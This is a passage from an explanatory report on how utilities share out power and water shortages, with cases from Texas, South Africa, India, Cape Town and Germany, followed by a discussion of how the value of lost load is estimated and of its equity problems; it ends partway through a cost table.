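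An earlier analysis found a much wider gap by race. In *Frozen Out in Texas* (April 2021), Carvallo, Hsu, Shah and colleagues estimated that 10% to 11% of people in mostly white areas had lost power, compared with 47% in high-minority areas. They used a cruder method, comparing the storm with six months of monthly averages and choosing a threshold of −2 without fitting it to utility data. Their estimates had a correlation of only 0.57 with county outage counts, compared with 0.84 in the 2023 study, so the smaller gap found in 2023 is more credible.

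Household data also show a racial disparity. The National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* cites a study by researchers at Columbia and Stanford in which Black households had 1.7 times the odds of white households of losing power for at least 24 straight hours. Shah cites a University of Houston survey that found a small difference, with 72% of Black and Latino respondents having lost power, compared with 66% of white respondents.

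The survey and satellite results match less closely on income. Castellanos and colleagues report that the poorest respondents to one survey were the most likely to have gone without power for four days or more. This doesn't necessarily contradict the satellite results, which don't measure how long outages lasted. The same power cut also did more harm to poorer people. Low-income Texans are more likely to live in badly insulated homes that lose heat quickly, and some tenants waited weeks for a plumber after their pipes burst.

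### How a rule that ignores race can produce the pattern

Oncor denied that wealth or race had affected where it cut power. A company spokesperson told Skibell (2021), in *Texas grid crisis exposes environmental justice rifts*, that it had based the cuts only on critical infrastructure and engineering considerations. Oncor's chief executive told state legislators that the outages had fallen about equally on the historically Black south of Dallas and its historically white north. But the company had no breakdown by ZIP code, according to Skibell and Lee (2021) in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts*, so outsiders couldn't check the claim.

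Oncor's account of its methods could be true and still fit Shah's results. Suppose two districts have 100,000 residents each. Half the residents of the first live on feeders that also supply a critical site, but only a tenth of the second do. The company needs to cut off 40,000 people and picks at random from the unprotected feeders, which serve 50,000 people in the first district and 90,000 in the second. About 14% of the first district and 26% of the second lose power. If the first district is mostly white and the second is not, this creates a racial gap even though nobody at the company considered race. Once rotation stops, the people who were cut off first stay without power for days.

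Carvallo and colleagues found that among poor and middle-income areas in Texas, mostly white areas had more than four times as many critical facilities per 1,000 people as areas with more minority residents.

Austin Energy kept the city's downtown network on because it supplied a medical centre, a COVID-19 care site and city hall, which also kept the surrounding office towers lit. On the morning of 16 February, 8% of customers in the downtown ZIP code had no power. In two ZIP codes of East Austin, historically home to low-income Black and Latino residents, the figure was 62% to 77%. A 1928 city ordinance created a "Negro District" east of downtown, and local politicians blame that history for the shortage of critical facilities there. This explanation fits the rest of the city less well. In a handful of areas, including some wealthy suburbs, 89% to 100% of customers lost power, and Skibell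 and Lee found no statistically significant link between income and outages across the utility's territory.

Protected feeders don't seem to account for the whole gap across the state. The gap persisted in Shah's models after they controlled for critical facilities, and a 16% reduction in the odds is modest. However, the models included only whether a facility was in the same block group as people's homes, not whether it shared a feeder with them, and one feeder can cross several block groups. Protection may therefore explain more of the gap than the models' results indicate.

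Shah makes no causal claim and lists several other explanations the study could not test. Transmission failures may have hit some counties harder than others. Local lines may have been in worse condition in some areas after years of low investment. ERCOT's orders, or the companies' choice of feeders, may also have been biased, but the satellite data cannot show whether they were. To settle the question, researchers would need each company's switching records for individual feeders, matched with data on the people each feeder serves. The utilities serving Houston and San Antonio declined to release neighbourhood figures. The state's Public Utility Commission said it would investigate who had lost power and why.

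### What Texas changed

State legislators responded with Senate Bill 3, which took effect in June 2021 and was mainly meant to prevent another shortage. It requires power stations to prepare for severe weather and undergo inspections. In October, the Public Utility Commission gave generators until 1 December to complete a first set of measures, such as windbreaks and insulation. The law also created a committee to map the facilities that the electricity supply depends on, and required the state's two energy regulators to write rules for designating gas sites as critical. Only sites that have prepared for bad weather can qualify. The Railroad Commission had already reworded its form in March so that gas producers could use it.

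The law did less about how companies share out the cuts. It requires at least one load-shedding drill every summer and every winter, and the commission must examine whether companies followed their shedding plans. Utilities must also tell customers how to apply for critical care status. Skibell noted in 2021 that this status gave households relying on a medical device advance notice of a disconnection but did not protect them from an outage.

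Rotation would work better with smaller groups of customers. FERC and NERC recommended that companies consider remote-controlled switches partway along their feeders, so that they could keep a hospital on while cutting off the streets beyond it. Smart meters might allow control house by house, but Joshua Rhodes, a grid researcher at the University of Texas, told Skibell and Lee that the systems behind the meters could handle only a couple of thousand requests a day, when the February emergency would have required millions. FERC and NERC's summary of the new law includes no requirement for companies to publish which neighbourhoods they cut off, or for how long.

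## How have places shared out shortages that lasted months or years?

The Texas emergency ended within a week, before anyone could challenge how companies had chosen their feeders. When a shortage lasts for months, people have time to study the rule for sharing it, take it to court or pay to avoid its effects. South Africa had scheduled power cuts on and off from 2008 to 2025, and much of India still has power cuts almost every day. Cape Town rationed water in 2017 and 2018. Germany spent the summer of 2022 working out which factories would lose gas first, but never had to cut any off.

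### South Africa's numbered stages

Eskom, a state-owned company, generates most of South Africa's electricity. In 1998 the cabinet approved a policy paper forecasting that the country would run out of spare capacity by 2007, as the North Gauteng High Court recounted in *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (2023). The cabinet nevertheless barred Eskom in 2001 from building plants for the domestic market. It lifted the ban in 2004, but the first unit of the new Medupi power station didn't start until 2015. By early 2023, demand exceeded supply by 4,000 to 6,000 MW at almost any hour.

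Eskom and the municipal utilities share out the cuts under *NRS 048-9* (2024), a national code from the energy regulator, NERSA, which makes compliance a condition of their licences. The code sets 16 stages, from one block of customers off at a time to all of them. At Stage 8, according to the news site Polity (2024), 40% of demand goes unserved and customers are off for 16 hours in every 32. Stage 16 would cut 80% of demand and leave homes and businesses without power for the full 32 hours. Each stage therefore cuts another 5% of demand and adds two hours without power in every 32, so Stage 6, which Eskom used extensively, works out at 12 hours.

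The 32-hour cycle is useful because it moves each district's cuts to different times of day. If a home loses power at 18:00 on Monday, a strict cycle brings the next cut at 02:00 on Wednesday and the one after that at 10:00 on Thursday, so no district is always off at supper time.

South African law requires "equitable participation" in the cuts. NERSA's code interprets this as general fairness and says equal treatment isn't always possible. Instead of losing supply, large industrial customers that meet certain criteria can reduce their load by 10% for every two stages. At Stage 6, these customers run at 70% of their normal load and choose which processes to stop, while households have no power 37.5% of the time. The working group that wrote the code had formal representatives from two industrial lobby groups, but its published list of members includes no organisation for household consumers.

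The code doesn't rank customers by their value to the economy. Its drafters considered such a ranking but left it out because it would need advanced meters, legal agreements and more research, and because no law gives any sector special status.

### Hospitals, schools and police stations in court

The code lists five ways to deal with critical sites, and taking them off the load-shedding schedule is the last resort. In 2023, 19 applicants, including political parties, trade unions and two hospital doctors, asked the High Court to overrule this preference. They wanted no load shedding at public hospitals and clinics, state schools, police stations, waterworks, phone and internet networks, or small businesses selling perishable food. If that was impossible, they wanted the state to supply generators or solar panels.

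Eskom conceded that load shedding caused suffering and harmed constitutional rights. The President replied that the government had no constitutional duty to supply electricity, and the government's lawyers warned the judges not to take over energy policy. In May 2023, three judges found that the state had repeatedly breached its duties and was infringing rights to healthcare, education and security. They thought emergency relief for a few kinds of site fell well short of taking over energy policy.

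As in Britain and Texas, some hospitals were too "embedded" in the local network to be spared power cuts on their own. The North Gauteng High Court therefore gave the Minister of Public Enterprises 60 days to take all reasonable steps to ensure "sufficient supply or generation" at public health facilities, state schools and police stations, and let him choose how, rather than ordering exemptions. Generators and solar panels would satisfy the order without adding to anyone else's cuts, so the dispute became about money. The government said every public hospital already had a generator. The judges answered that many were too small or ran out of diesel, and that hospitals were buying fuel with money meant for salaries and medicines.

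The order never took effect. Applications for leave to appeal suspended it, and it lapsed that September when the applicants withdrew the rest of their case. On 1 December, the North Gauteng High Court's second judgment in *United Democratic Movement and Others v Eskom Holdings SOC Ltd and Others* (2023) revived it in a parallel case brought by the Democratic Alliance, another political party. This time the judges directed the order at the new Minister of Electricity and set a deadline of 31 January 2024.

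The minister had told the judges that 76 of the 213 hospitals identified for exemption were off the schedule, but a health official had given the same figures in March. Solar panels and batteries for the other 137 would cost R10.1 billion, about as much as three years of diesel and other running costs at R3.3 billion a year. The minister offered nothing for schools or police stations. Schools in poor communities were closing at Stage 4 and above, and their pupils missed school meals as well as lessons. The judges declined to appoint an independent supervisor for the national energy plan because they thought that would be taking over the government's role. In October 2024 the Supreme Court of Appeal refused the government leave to appeal but granted it to Eskom, according to ActionSA's *SCA denies govt's efforts to appeal historic loadshedding judgment* (2024), a statement from a party to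 the case.

### Cuts for unpaid bills, and who could avoid the cuts

Eskom makes a second kind of cut, which it calls load reduction. In areas with many illegal connections, it switches off feeders at busy times to stop equipment from overloading, even when the country has power to spare. SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026), from the government news agency, reports that the practice affected 971 feeders and about 1.69 million customers, almost a quarter of Eskom's total. By November 2026 the number of affected customers had fallen to 102,551, and Eskom plans to end load reduction by 2027.

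Because Eskom switches off whole feeders, a household that pays every bill loses power along with a neighbour who has bypassed the meter. Eskom is now installing smart meters to change this. Some of the illegal use may come from people entitled to free electricity, since only 27% of the 2.1 million customers eligible for a free basic allowance are registered for it.

Whole towns can lose power over a debt too, since many municipalities buy electricity from Eskom and resell it. After Eskom limited supply to indebted municipalities, residents won an interim order restoring it. According to the Constitutional Court's summary, the High Court reasoned that Eskom stood to lose money, while the harm to residents was irreparable. The Constitutional Court dismissed Eskom's appeal. *Makhanda high court halts drastic Eskom power cuts for troubled Karoo municipality* (Ellis, 2026) describes a later dispute,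 in which Eskom planned cuts of up to 14 hours a day in three small towns because their municipality owed it R532 million. Residents who had paid the municipality in full would also have lost power. A judge provisionally stopped the cuts in June 2026.

Equal turns on the rota still left some households without power for longer than others, because those with enough money could buy solar panels and batteries. *Residential Welfare-Loss from Electricity Supply Interruptions in South Africa* (Toto, 2026) used data on 16,851 households to estimate their losses from interruptions. Poorer households lost more relative to their income, and households could eliminate the loss by buying home solar if the government paid at least 40% of the cost. Toto concluded that subsidies would help the poorest fifth of households most, as they were the least able to buy a system without help. The court saw the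 same division in education, where private schools generally had backup power and township schools closed.

The shortage has ended, at least for now. allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), which carries a statement by Eskom, dates the run without load shedding from 16 May 2025. On 30 November 2026, when the run had passed 560 days, SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026) reported about 6,600 MW of surplus capacity.

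### Electricity and elections in India

An official who decides case by case which feeders to cut could in principle do better than a rota, by sparing a clinic one week and an examination hall the next. But research from India suggests that officials and politicians often use this freedom for other purposes.

Governments may hold elections when things are going well, which makes it hard to prove that an election caused a change in supply. Baskaran, Min and Uppal (2015), in *Election cycles and electricity provision*, avoided this problem by studying special elections, which fill seats that fall vacant between general elections. A vacancy caused by a legislator's death, for example, has nothing to do with the state of the local grid. Their data covered about 4,000 state constituencies, according to a summary by the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation. They found that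 state governments steered electricity towards constituencies that were about to vote. This shift didn't reflect need, since patients and pumps require as much power in other years.

Politicians can also give away electricity by not charging for it. *Electoral cycles in electricity losses in India* (Min and Golden, 2014) examined four decades of records from Uttar Pradesh on power that the utility supplied but never billed. These losses tended to rise just before state elections. In the 146 constituencies that re-elected their legislator in 2007, losses were 33%, compared with 30% in the other 257, according to IGC's *Local level estimates of corruption and theft in the energy sector*. The gap is small, and it shows only a correlation. Tolerating theft may win votes, or well-connected legislators may be better both at winning votes and at getting theft tolerated.

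*The Price of Power* (Mahadevan, 2020) has a stronger design. It uses every electricity bill from one large state to compare constituencies that the winning party narrowly took with those it narrowly lost. These places should be much alike, so a sudden difference between them after the election probably comes from political control. Billed consumption was lower in the winning party's constituencies, but satellite images of lights at night showed that people there were using more. Mahadevan's later summary, *Dimmed Lights* (2024), attributes the mismatch to manipulated bills, a covert subsidy that left utilities with less money to supply everyone reliably. These findings concern who pays for electricity and don't show that anyone chose feeders by party.

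Financial incentives can influence who gets electricity, even when no politician is involved. Utilities in Delhi charge shops and factories more so that they can charge households less, and household and farm tariffs in India often cover under half the cost of supply. Khanna and Rowe (2024), in *The long-run value of electricity reliability in India*, note that utilities therefore have a reason to favour feeders with many commercial customers, because they earn more per unit there. This incentive changes whenever the regulator revises the tariffs. Khanna and Rowe used those changes, combined with each feeder's share of commercial customers, to isolate the effect of outages on more than a million households. An extra hour of outages a month reduced a household's consumption by 4.8%. They also note that many state-owned utilities cut customers off when they could have bought more power on the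 wholesale market, so part of India's shortage comes from utilities choosing not to buy electricity they would sell at a loss.

None of these studies compares officials' choices with a rota on the same feeders, so they can't show how much better a fixed rule would have done. They do show that officials' choices followed votes and revenue, though detecting this took satellite data and years of billing records. South Africans could check whether Eskom was keeping to its published schedule just by noting when their power went off and came back.

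### Cape Town's water, 2017–18

A water utility can meter each household's use and restrict the flow to a house without stopping it. After three dry winters, Cape Town set a limit of 87 litres per person a day in September 2017 and lowered it to 50 litres in February 2018. If the dams fell to 13.5% of capacity, a point the city called Day Zero, it planned to shut off most household taps and hand out 25 litres per person a day at about 200 collection points. The city would have kept hospitals supplied where possible. It would have done the same for crowded informal settlements, where people shared standpipes, because cutting them off would have saved little water and risked an outbreak of disease.

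The limit was for each person, but a meter measures only a property's total use. The city concentrated on houses that used more than 6,000 litres a month, which is 50 litres a day for each of four people. Ten people on one plot, some of them tenants in backyard rooms, would have needed 15,000 litres to get the same ration. They could apply for a higher allowance if they knew about it and could document who lived there. The city fitted heavy users' properties with flow restrictors, which stop the supply once a house has used its daily quota. It had used these devices for years to control debt in poor districts, and during the drought it began fitting them in rich ones too.

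Higher prices helped reduce water use. From July 2017 only registered poor households still got their first 6,000 litres a month free, and rates for heavy use rose steeply. Consumption fell from about 1.2 billion litres a day in early 2015 to a little over 500 million in 2018. Wealthier households could cut the most because they had been filling pools and watering lawns, but they could also drill boreholes and keep their gardens.

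As people saved water, the city lost revenue. In December 2017 it proposed a drought charge based on property values, so owners of expensive houses would have paid more. Tens of thousands of people objected, many of them annoyed that their bills would rise after they had cut their water use, and the city dropped the plan within weeks.

The national government, which controls the main dams, made its deepest cut to agriculture, reducing farmers' allocation by 60% and the city's by 45%. Cutting water to orchards can do more lasting harm than cutting it to lawns, because dead trees take years to replace. Seasonal workers also lost wages as harvests shrank. In February 2018, a group of fruit growers with water to spare released about 10 billion litres to the city, enough for roughly 20 days at the reduced rate of use. The winter rains came a few months later, and the city never had to shut off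 the taps.

### Germany's attempt to rank its factories

In June 2022, Russia began reducing gas deliveries to Germany, which had been buying about 55% of its gas imports from Russia. A 2017 EU regulation requires every member state to protect households in a gas emergency, and allows it to add small businesses, essential social services and some district heating. If the German government had declared an emergency, the last of three alert levels, the Federal Network Agency would have decided which unprotected customers, mostly industrial firms, could still take gas.

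That spring, trade associations argued that their own members were indispensable. Glassmakers pointed to their furnaces and to the bottles that hold medicines, and chemical companies to the many products made from their materials. The agency collected data from about 2,500 of the largest users. In May it published the criteria it would apply, including a plant's size, how much notice it needed before a shutdown, the damage a shutdown would cause and the importance of its products to the public.

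It did not turn these criteria into a list of industries, because the right choice would depend on where gas was short and for how long, and because industries depend on each other in ways that are hard to trace. Cutting off gas to a packaging plant that seems expendable, for example, could leave a drug company without packaging. These are serious reasons to decide case by case, but doing so would have left officials making choices worth billions of euros under intense lobbying, and firms couldn't have known in advance whether their gas would be cut.

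In July 2022 Robert Habeck, then Germany's economy minister, questioned the priority given to households. He argued that it made sense in a short interruption, but that a shortage of several months could do lasting damage to industry, so households should contribute too. The law did not change. High prices, new suppliers and a mild winter then made the ranking unnecessary. EU countries had agreed on a voluntary target of cutting gas use by 15%, and they cut it by about 18% between August 2022 and March 2023. Germany subsidised 80% of each household's past consumption and left the rest at the market price, so households still had a reason to use less. Under this scheme, the households that had used the most gas also received the most money.

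### Turns, need, payment and output

Suppose a town has four feeders of 10 MW each and is 10 MW short all day, so one feeder has to be off at any time. Feeder A serves a poor district where many people don't pay, B a suburb with solar roofs, C the streets around a clinic, and D an industrial estate. The rule decides how many hours each is off:

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
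| Need: spare the clinic | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Payment record: worst payers first | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Economic output: lowest first | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules in the last two rows give such harsh results because they rank the feeders from first to last. Exempting the industrial estate for its output and rotating the cuts among the other three feeders would instead leave each of those three without power for eight hours. The poor district comes last under both rankings because measures in money tend to rate people with little money low. Homes in the suburb may still have power throughout their six hours of scheduled cuts.

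Equal turns are simple to administer, which helps to explain why South Africa could keep the system going for years. Rationing by need failed some of Cape Town's crowded households because the city didn't know how many people lived in them. A payment rule appeals to a utility with debts, but it is fair only if the utility can tell which customers haven't paid and which of those couldn't afford to. A utility can't make either distinction when it applies the rule to a whole feeder or municipal account.

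Neither South Africa nor Germany adopted a published ranking of customers by economic output, though both had strong reasons to limit the damage to their economies. Such a ranking would need a credible estimate of what each customer loses when the supply stops.

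## What is an hour without electricity worth?

Economists measure what customers lose in a power cut with the value of lost load (VOLL), an estimate in money for each megawatt-hour not supplied. The formula is a single division:

VOLL = loss from the power cut ÷ electricity not supplied

If an hour without power costs a household $7 and the household would have used 1.8 kilowatt-hours (0.0018 MWh) in that hour, its value of lost load (VOLL) is about $3,900 per MWh.

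Meter records show the amount of electricity involved in a power cut, but the resulting loss is harder to measure. A factory can add up its spoiled materials, lost sales and wages paid to idle workers, while most of what a family loses in a cold, dark house has no market price. Some economists infer the loss from what people spend on generators, or divide a region's economic output by the electricity it uses. Surveys cover more kinds of loss, although people may not behave in a real power cut as they say they would.

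### The Texas survey of 2024

Texas regulators wanted a VOLL to help them set a reliability standard, so ERCOT hired consultants to estimate one. The Brattle Group's *Value of Lost Load Study Final Report* describes their survey, which ran from March to May 2024. Respondents considered imaginary power cuts that differed in length, season, starting time and warning.

Households had a yes-or-no choice. For each power cut, the consultants offered them an imaginary backup service that would keep the power on for a one-time fee. Anyone who accepted a low fee then saw a higher one, and anyone who refused a high fee saw a lower one. The consultants fitted the answers to a standard model of choice, which in simplified form is:

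chance of accepting = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−*k*(*W* − *p*)))

Here *p* is the fee, *W* is the value the household puts on avoiding that power cut, *k* measures how strongly people react to price, and *e* is about 2.718. When the fee equals *W*, the chance of accepting is one half. The consultants could therefore look for the fee that about half of similar households would accept, without asking anyone to name a sum. The average *W* was $7.03 for a one-hour cut and $11.72 for two hours, and it rose by $1.38 for each further hour up to 16. For a five-minute cut, the consultants could not detect any willingness to pay.

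Businesses estimated their costs directly. Many expected a short power cut to cost them nothing, so the consultants modelled the chance of any loss separately from its size. They also discarded implausible answers, including 332 pairs of answers that gave the longer cut a lower cost.

The consultants invited households by email only, and 2,991 of the 88,667 they contacted (3.4%) completed the survey. The completion rate for businesses was 1.2%. Only 36 large businesses replied, so the consultants added 26 responses from a similar survey in Texas.

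So few people replied that they may not be typical. The consultants therefore reweighted the results to match census figures on income and on urban and rural residence, along with data on electricity use. This barely changed the one-hour figure for homes, which had been $7.08. That is reassuring about the characteristics they adjusted for, but reweighting can't correct for differences within a group, such as any difference between poor households that answer a ten-minute email survey and poor households that ignore it. Households with no email address on file couldn't take part.

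| Length of cut | Homes ($/MWh) | Small businesses ($/MWh) | Larger businesses ($/MWh) | Overall ($/MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,964 | 666,907 | 22,721 | 35,685 |
| 4 hours | 2,039 | 253,454 | 8,064 | 13,340 |
| 16 hours | 1,091 | 239,280 | 9,463 | 13,581 |

The value for small businesses is so high because it is calculated by dividing their losses by their electricity use. On average, a small business lost $1,268 in an hour without power but used only slightly more electricity than a home. Small businesses consume about 3% of the region's electricity yet account for more than half of the overall one-hour value. That value is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about $25,000 to $53,000.

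### What a program would do with these values

The consultants estimated VOLL for planning, which includes setting a reliability target, and ERCOT recommended the overall figure of about $35,000 for that purpose. Neither proposed using the values to choose whose power to cut. However, the values are in the same units as a penalty weight, so anyone who wanted a dispatch program to reflect customers' losses could use them as the weights.

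Suppose an operator has to cut 100 MW for one hour. Cutting homes "costs" 100 × $3,964, or about $0.4 million, while cutting larger businesses costs 100 × $22,721, or about $2.3 million. A program that minimises this cost will cut every home it can before it cuts any larger business. To reach 100 MW, it disconnects about 56,000 homes at $7 each instead of about 300 businesses at $7,400 each.

Real feeders serve a mix of customers, which makes the ranking stranger. Electricity on a feeder that serves only homes is valued at $3,964 per MWh. If small shops use 3% of the electricity, the average rises to nearly $24,000, which is higher than the value for a feeder that serves only larger businesses. The order in which neighbourhoods lose power could therefore depend on which ones have a few hairdressers and cafés.

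Under these values, rotating an outage also costs more than leaving the same homes dark. Suppose a shortage of 100 MW lasts 16 hours, so customers go without 1,600 MWh. If the same homes stay dark throughout, the cost is 1,600 MWh × $1,091 per MWh, or about $1.7 million. If sixteen groups of homes take one hour each, it is 1,600 MWh × $3,964 per MWh, or about $6.3 million. The program therefore leaves the first group dark for all 16 hours.

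If a cut of *t* hours causes a loss of *C*(*t*), sharing a shortage of *T* hours equally among *n* groups costs *n* × *C*(*T*/*n*), and leaving it all to one group costs *C*(*T*). Sharing costs more whenever the average loss per hour falls as the cut gets longer. In Texas it falls from $7 for a single hour to about $2 an hour over 16 hours. Sharing still costs more if the rota is announced in advance. Households valued avoiding a cut at $1.65 less if they were warned of it, which lowers the cost of rotation to about $4.8 million and the cost of the long cut to about $1.6 million.

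Part of that fall is believable, since the interruption itself comes in the first hour and people can then adapt or go elsewhere. But some of the worst losses come later. Food spoils after several hours, a house takes time to get cold, and a ventilator stops when its battery runs out. For households facing these losses, the sixteenth hour may be much worse than the first, and rotating the outages would reduce the total harm.

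### Dividing by megawatt-hours

In 2026 the trade body for Britain's energy networks published a new estimate of VOLL, £23,271 per MWh, from NERA, an economics consultancy. This is close to the estimate Britain had been using, £23,575 in 2025 prices, because both numbers in the division had fallen. Customers used less electricity than before, and they would accept less compensation for a short power cut, perhaps because more of their devices have batteries.

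Dividing by the electricity used also produces an odd result for winter. NERA found that people mind power cuts more in winter than in summer, yet the winter VOLL is lower. Suppose a household would want £10 for losing an hour of power in winter, when it uses 0.6 kilowatt-hours, and £8 in summer, when it uses 0.4. Its VOLL is about £16,700 per MWh in winter and £20,000 in summer. A planner who looked only at these values might spend more on preventing summer cuts, which people mind less. The consultants ask whether it is time to stop reporting VOLL per megawatt-hour.

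Dividing the loss by megawatt-hours is useful during a shortage. An operator who needs to cut demand by 100 MW has to disconnect fewer households in winter, because each is using more, so the loss per megawatt-hour is the right figure for comparing ways to make that cut. But it is a misleading measure of how badly a power cut affects the people who experience it.

### Paying for supply or giving it up

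The British researchers mainly asked people how much compensation they would accept for a power cut, whereas the Texas survey asked households what they would pay to avoid one. The choice of question matters a great deal. Electricity North West's *Value of Lost Load to Customers* (2018) reports a survey of about 6,000 homes and small or medium-sized businesses across Britain, run by a network company in the north-west of England. It asked both questions:

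| Customers | Willing to pay (£/MWh) | Willing to accept (£/MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Homes | 2,000 | 17,500 |
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 17,500 | 47,500 |

People generally want more for giving up something they regard as theirs than they would pay to get it. The company used the higher values, based on what customers would accept for losing a reliable supply, because its customers already have one. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement that customers are already entitled to a reliable supply, rather than still having to buy it.

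That judgement could reverse the first example. The British households asked for almost nine times as much compensation for a power cut as they would pay to avoid one. If the same ratio held in Texas, the one-hour value for households would be about $35,000 per MWh, well above the $22,721 for larger businesses, and the program would cut power to the businesses first. Nobody has shown that the British ratio applies in Texas, but the ranking of households and businesses may depend more on whether a survey asks about payment or compensation than on the effects of a power cut.

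### Income and willingness to pay

A household with $20 left until payday can't offer $50 for backup power, however badly it needs it. Willingness to pay therefore depends on both how much people need electricity and how much money they have. Other ways of estimating the loss have a similar problem. In *Equity in Energy Resilience*, a report from a Californian research institute, Murphy and Kwoka compared two households in the San Francisco Bay Area during an eight-hour power cut. At their normal wages, the lost hours were worth $60 to a household earning $15,000 a year and $2,138 to one earning $534,600.

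With a week's spoiled groceries included, the losses came to $153 for the poor household and $2,408 for the rich one. By that measure, the rich household's power cut is about sixteen times as important. But the poor household loses 53% of its weekly income, and the rich one 23%. The dollar amounts are correct, but they don't show that the poor household may now miss a rent payment.

The effect of income on survey answers is less certain. *Shedding light on the economic costs of long-duration power outages* (Macmillan, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reviews the research and cites a large analysis of American utility surveys in which willingness to pay rose with income. In the British survey, people in unskilled jobs, pensioners and students as a group asked for 22% less compensation than average. But households that struggled to afford heating asked for 24% more, perhaps because they had more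 to fear from a cold house.

Murphy and Kwoka argue that utilities relying on these methods will spend more on reliability in wealthy neighbourhoods. That depends on how the utilities apply the values. A single VOLL for all of Texas counts every megawatt-hour equally, whoever loses it. The risk arises when a company calculates a separate VOLL for each part of its network, as Electricity North West proposed, because a line serving poor customers may then seem less worth repairing.

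The British survey also found that past experience affected the answers. Customers with the least reliable supply asked for only about 40% of the average compensation, though the sample was small. They may have lower expectations or be better prepared. A company that followed their answers would invest least where power cuts are already most common. The network company recognised this problem and said that using separate values for different groups of customers raised questions of fairness that needed more research.

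### What the surveys leave out

Asking people with medical needs doesn't solve the problem of valuing those needs. In the British survey, customers who depended on medical equipment asked for 23% less compensation than average, probably because many of them had low incomes. In Texas, households with health needs would pay more than others to avoid short power cuts, but the difference disappeared for longer cuts. If their answers reflected medical danger, one would expect the difference to grow.

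Surveys of organisations have a different gap. Each respondent reports its own costs, which leaves out losses to other people. A hospital can count cancelled appointments and overtime, but not the loss to a patient who dies. In the Texas survey, customers responsible for public safety, including hospitals, fire stations and waterworks, reported an average loss of $3,680 per power cut, compared with $50,180 for the group containing refineries and data centres. Likewise, a gas producer might report only a small loss when a power cut stops a well, even if a power station depends on the gas.

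The consultants also told businesses to assume that the power cut affected only their own site. This is a sensible way to value an outage caused by a fallen line. But in an emergency like that of February 2021, suppliers, petrol stations and neighbours lose power too, so a business can't easily move its work and a family may have nowhere warm to go.

Long power cuts are the largest gap in these estimates. The Brattle Group estimates that Texas households would pay an average of $43.60 to avoid three days without power, only $13 more than to avoid one day. If all 4.5 million customers who lost power in 2021 were households, this would come to about $196 million. At least 210 people died, so the total is less than $1 million per death, even if the cold, burst pipes and spoiled food are given no value. The Brattle Group warns against using its one-day and three-day values directly to plan for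 such events.

Few people have lived through a long power cut, and a brief survey does little to help them imagine one. In *Assessing the Cost of Large-Scale Power Outages to Residential Customers*, Baik, Davis and Morgan (2018) tested how people's answers change when they have more time and information. They interviewed 73 Pittsburgh-area residents for about an hour each on a hypothetical 24-hour power cut during a hot weekend. The residents learned which services would stop working, then used cards to work out which appliances they would run with only 20 amps. They stated their willingness to pay at the start, after the card exercise, and again after estimating how much food they would lose.

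By the end of the study, participants valued electricity for their most important appliances at $1.20 per kilowatt-hour, up from $0.75, and electricity for everything else at $0.35, down from $0.51. They had also become more certain of their answers. The sample was small and not random, so the amounts matter less than the direction of change. People who better understood a long power cut distinguished more sharply between what they needed and what they could do without. The amount participants offered to pay depended only weakly on how much electricity they were buying, which is a reason to doubt any precise value per megawatt-hour.

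### Why economists use VOLL anyway

Reliability costs money, so planners have to decide how much to buy even if they refuse to put a value on it. Their decision then implies a value that nobody has published or defended. With an explicit value of lost load (VOLL), anyone can check the survey behind it and object. The basic planning rule is to keep improving reliability until the next improvement would cost more than the losses it prevents.

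A poor household's low answer is also useful, because customers usually pay for a stronger grid through their bills. If a household would pay at most $10 a year for fewer power cuts and the utility adds $50 to its bill, the household is worse off, even if the improvement works. Macmillan and colleagues point out that poorer communities already spend a larger share of their income on energy. They add that wealthier customers may object to paying for improvements that don't benefit them.

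Directing scarce power to where it is worth most can also prevent large losses. In one simulation the same review describes, an earthquake leaves Memphis short of electricity for 15 weeks. Bottlenecks between industries reduce economic output by 79% at first and by 8.6% over the whole period. If the electricity goes to the industries causing the worst bottlenecks, the losses fall to 12.5% and 0.58%. Such models tend to exaggerate losses because they assume that businesses can't adapt, and the German regulator found such links between industries hard to trace in practice. But the potential benefit is too large to dismiss, and some of it would go to households that depend on those industries for work.

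This reasoning is based on the Kaldor–Hicks test, under which a policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. Economists who accept the test usually rely on taxes and benefits to address fairness.

These arguments are much stronger for planning than for choosing whom to cut. A household that gets a less reliable grid because it didn't want to pay for a better one at least keeps the money, but one that loses power because its VOLL is low gets no discount, and nobody pays it the $7 that the program counted as its loss. A utility could change this by paying customers who volunteer for a later place in the queue, but using different weights in the dispatch program doesn't compensate the households that are cut.

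### Proposed corrections

The simplest correction for income is to multiply each household's loss by a weight. In an appendix to the Electricity North West report, the economist Iain Fraser gives the usual formula:

weight = (average income ÷ household's income)^*e*

In this formula, *e* sets how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. When *e* is 0, every household has a weight of 1. When *e* is 1, a household with half the average income has a weight of 2. The British Treasury's guidance cites an estimate of 1.3, which raises that weight to about 2.5. When the network company adjusted for income, the value for customers who depended on medical equipment rose from 23% below average to 3% above it.

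The weights could change the order among homes but would often leave homes behind businesses. In the Texas example, a home needs a weight of about 5.7 to match the value for larger businesses. With *e* at 1.3, a household gets that weight if its income is about a quarter of the average, and it would need that weight even if its unweighted VOLL was no lower than other households'. The choice of *e* is a value judgement, and the Treasury advises analysts to show their results with and without weights so that readers can see the effect.

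Other researchers want separate values for different customers. New Zealand's Electricity Authority concluded in 2013 that a single value of lost load (VOLL) for all consumers was inappropriate. Separate values describe customers' losses better, but without income weights they also let differences in wealth affect the decision. A single average avoids this, but it also ignores differences in need.

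Some economists now include harms that short surveys miss when they estimate the cost of long power cuts. Berkeley Lab, the American laboratory whose questionnaire the Texas consultants adapted, designed its cost calculator for local cuts of up to 24 hours and uses a separate economic model for regional cuts lasting many days. In Britain, Storm Arwen left nearly 4,000 customers without power for more than a week in 2021, and the north-west's network company commissioned a method for estimating the cost of cuts longer than 12 hours. Economic Insight's *Methodology for Estimating the Costs of Long-Duration Supply Interruptions* (2025) starts with a VOLL of £167 per household per day and adds other costs.

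The consultants work through the case of a highly vulnerable household with an electric car that loses power for five days, four of them working days:

| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| VOLL | £167 × 5 days | £835 |
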